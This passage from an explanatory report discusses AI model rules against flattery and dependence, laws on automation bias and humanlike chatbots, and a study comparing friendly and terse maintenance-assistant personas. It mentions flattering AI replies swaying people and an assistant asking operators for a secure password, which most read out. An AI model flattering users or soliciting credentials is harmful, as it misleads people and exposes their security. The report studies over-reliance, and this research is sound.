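| Don't flatter or agree to please (Anthropic, OpenAI) | People trusted supportive replies more than critical ones, but no group saw neutral replies |
| Don't encourage dependence (Anthropic, OpenAI) | No direct test of the rule |
| Fail a task rather than break a rule (Microsoft) | No direct test of the rule |

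The first two rows show why a rule's wording matters. A model can follow Anthropic's rule perfectly and still mislead people if it judges its own uncertainty poorly. OpenAI's ranking depends on whether the answer is right, which is closer to what users need, but a model can apply it only as well as it can predict its own errors.

### Laws on humanlike design and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, a reminder of this kind, improved appropriate reliance on only one of two tasks.

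Other laws deal with agents that people could mistake for a person. The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. California passed a similar rule for companion chatbots in 2025, which also requires regular reminders for children. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would also forbid companies from designing humanlike AI services to replace social contact.

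Telling people they are talking to a machine protects them from being deceived about that, but it may not change how much they rely on it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies influenced people about equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written them.

### Would a restrained persona drive users away?

People might not use an agent that hedges, asks for approval and avoids small talk, and someone who abandons a good agent is under-relying on it. Most users in the ten-country study wanted a more humanlike chatbot, and in the REL-A.I. experiment far fewer people chose to keep working with an agent that sounded unsure.

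*AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) directly compares two personas for a voice assistant that guided experienced operators through maintenance at a pharmaceutical manufacturer. One persona was a friendly expert colleague, and the other spoke tersely, as if it were the machine they were repairing. Trust, usability and workload didn't differ significantly between the two. But operators described the terse persona as distant, cold and even aggressive. They also seemed to second-guess it more, and one operator became angry and then "defiant".

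Vasiliu and Guarese see this friction as a possible safeguard against over-reliance. The study can't show that it works, since neither persona caused anyone to fail a task, and second-guessing good instructions is under-reliance. Some of the more experienced operators preferred the terse version for familiar work, so a company could let operators choose their persona. Persona may matter less in a workplace. Nearly all the operators read out a supposedly secure password when the assistant asked for it, perhaps because their employer had endorsed the system.

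User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a remedy for over-reliance works. Clarifying questions made people more satisfied but also led them to accept more errors, and highlighting made people think less of the advice without helping them much. A company that chose between the two by user ratings would pick clarifying questions, which increased over-reliance.

The objection is strongest against an agent that is cold or doubtful about everything, and the successful remedies don't require an agent to be either. An agent can be friendly about both invoices and contracts and still say that it often gets contracts wrong. The company would have to measure the agent's accuracy again after making it friendlier, because training for warmth can introduce errors. It would also have to find out whether people keep using such an agent for months. These trials couldn't measure that, since most lasted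 a single session.
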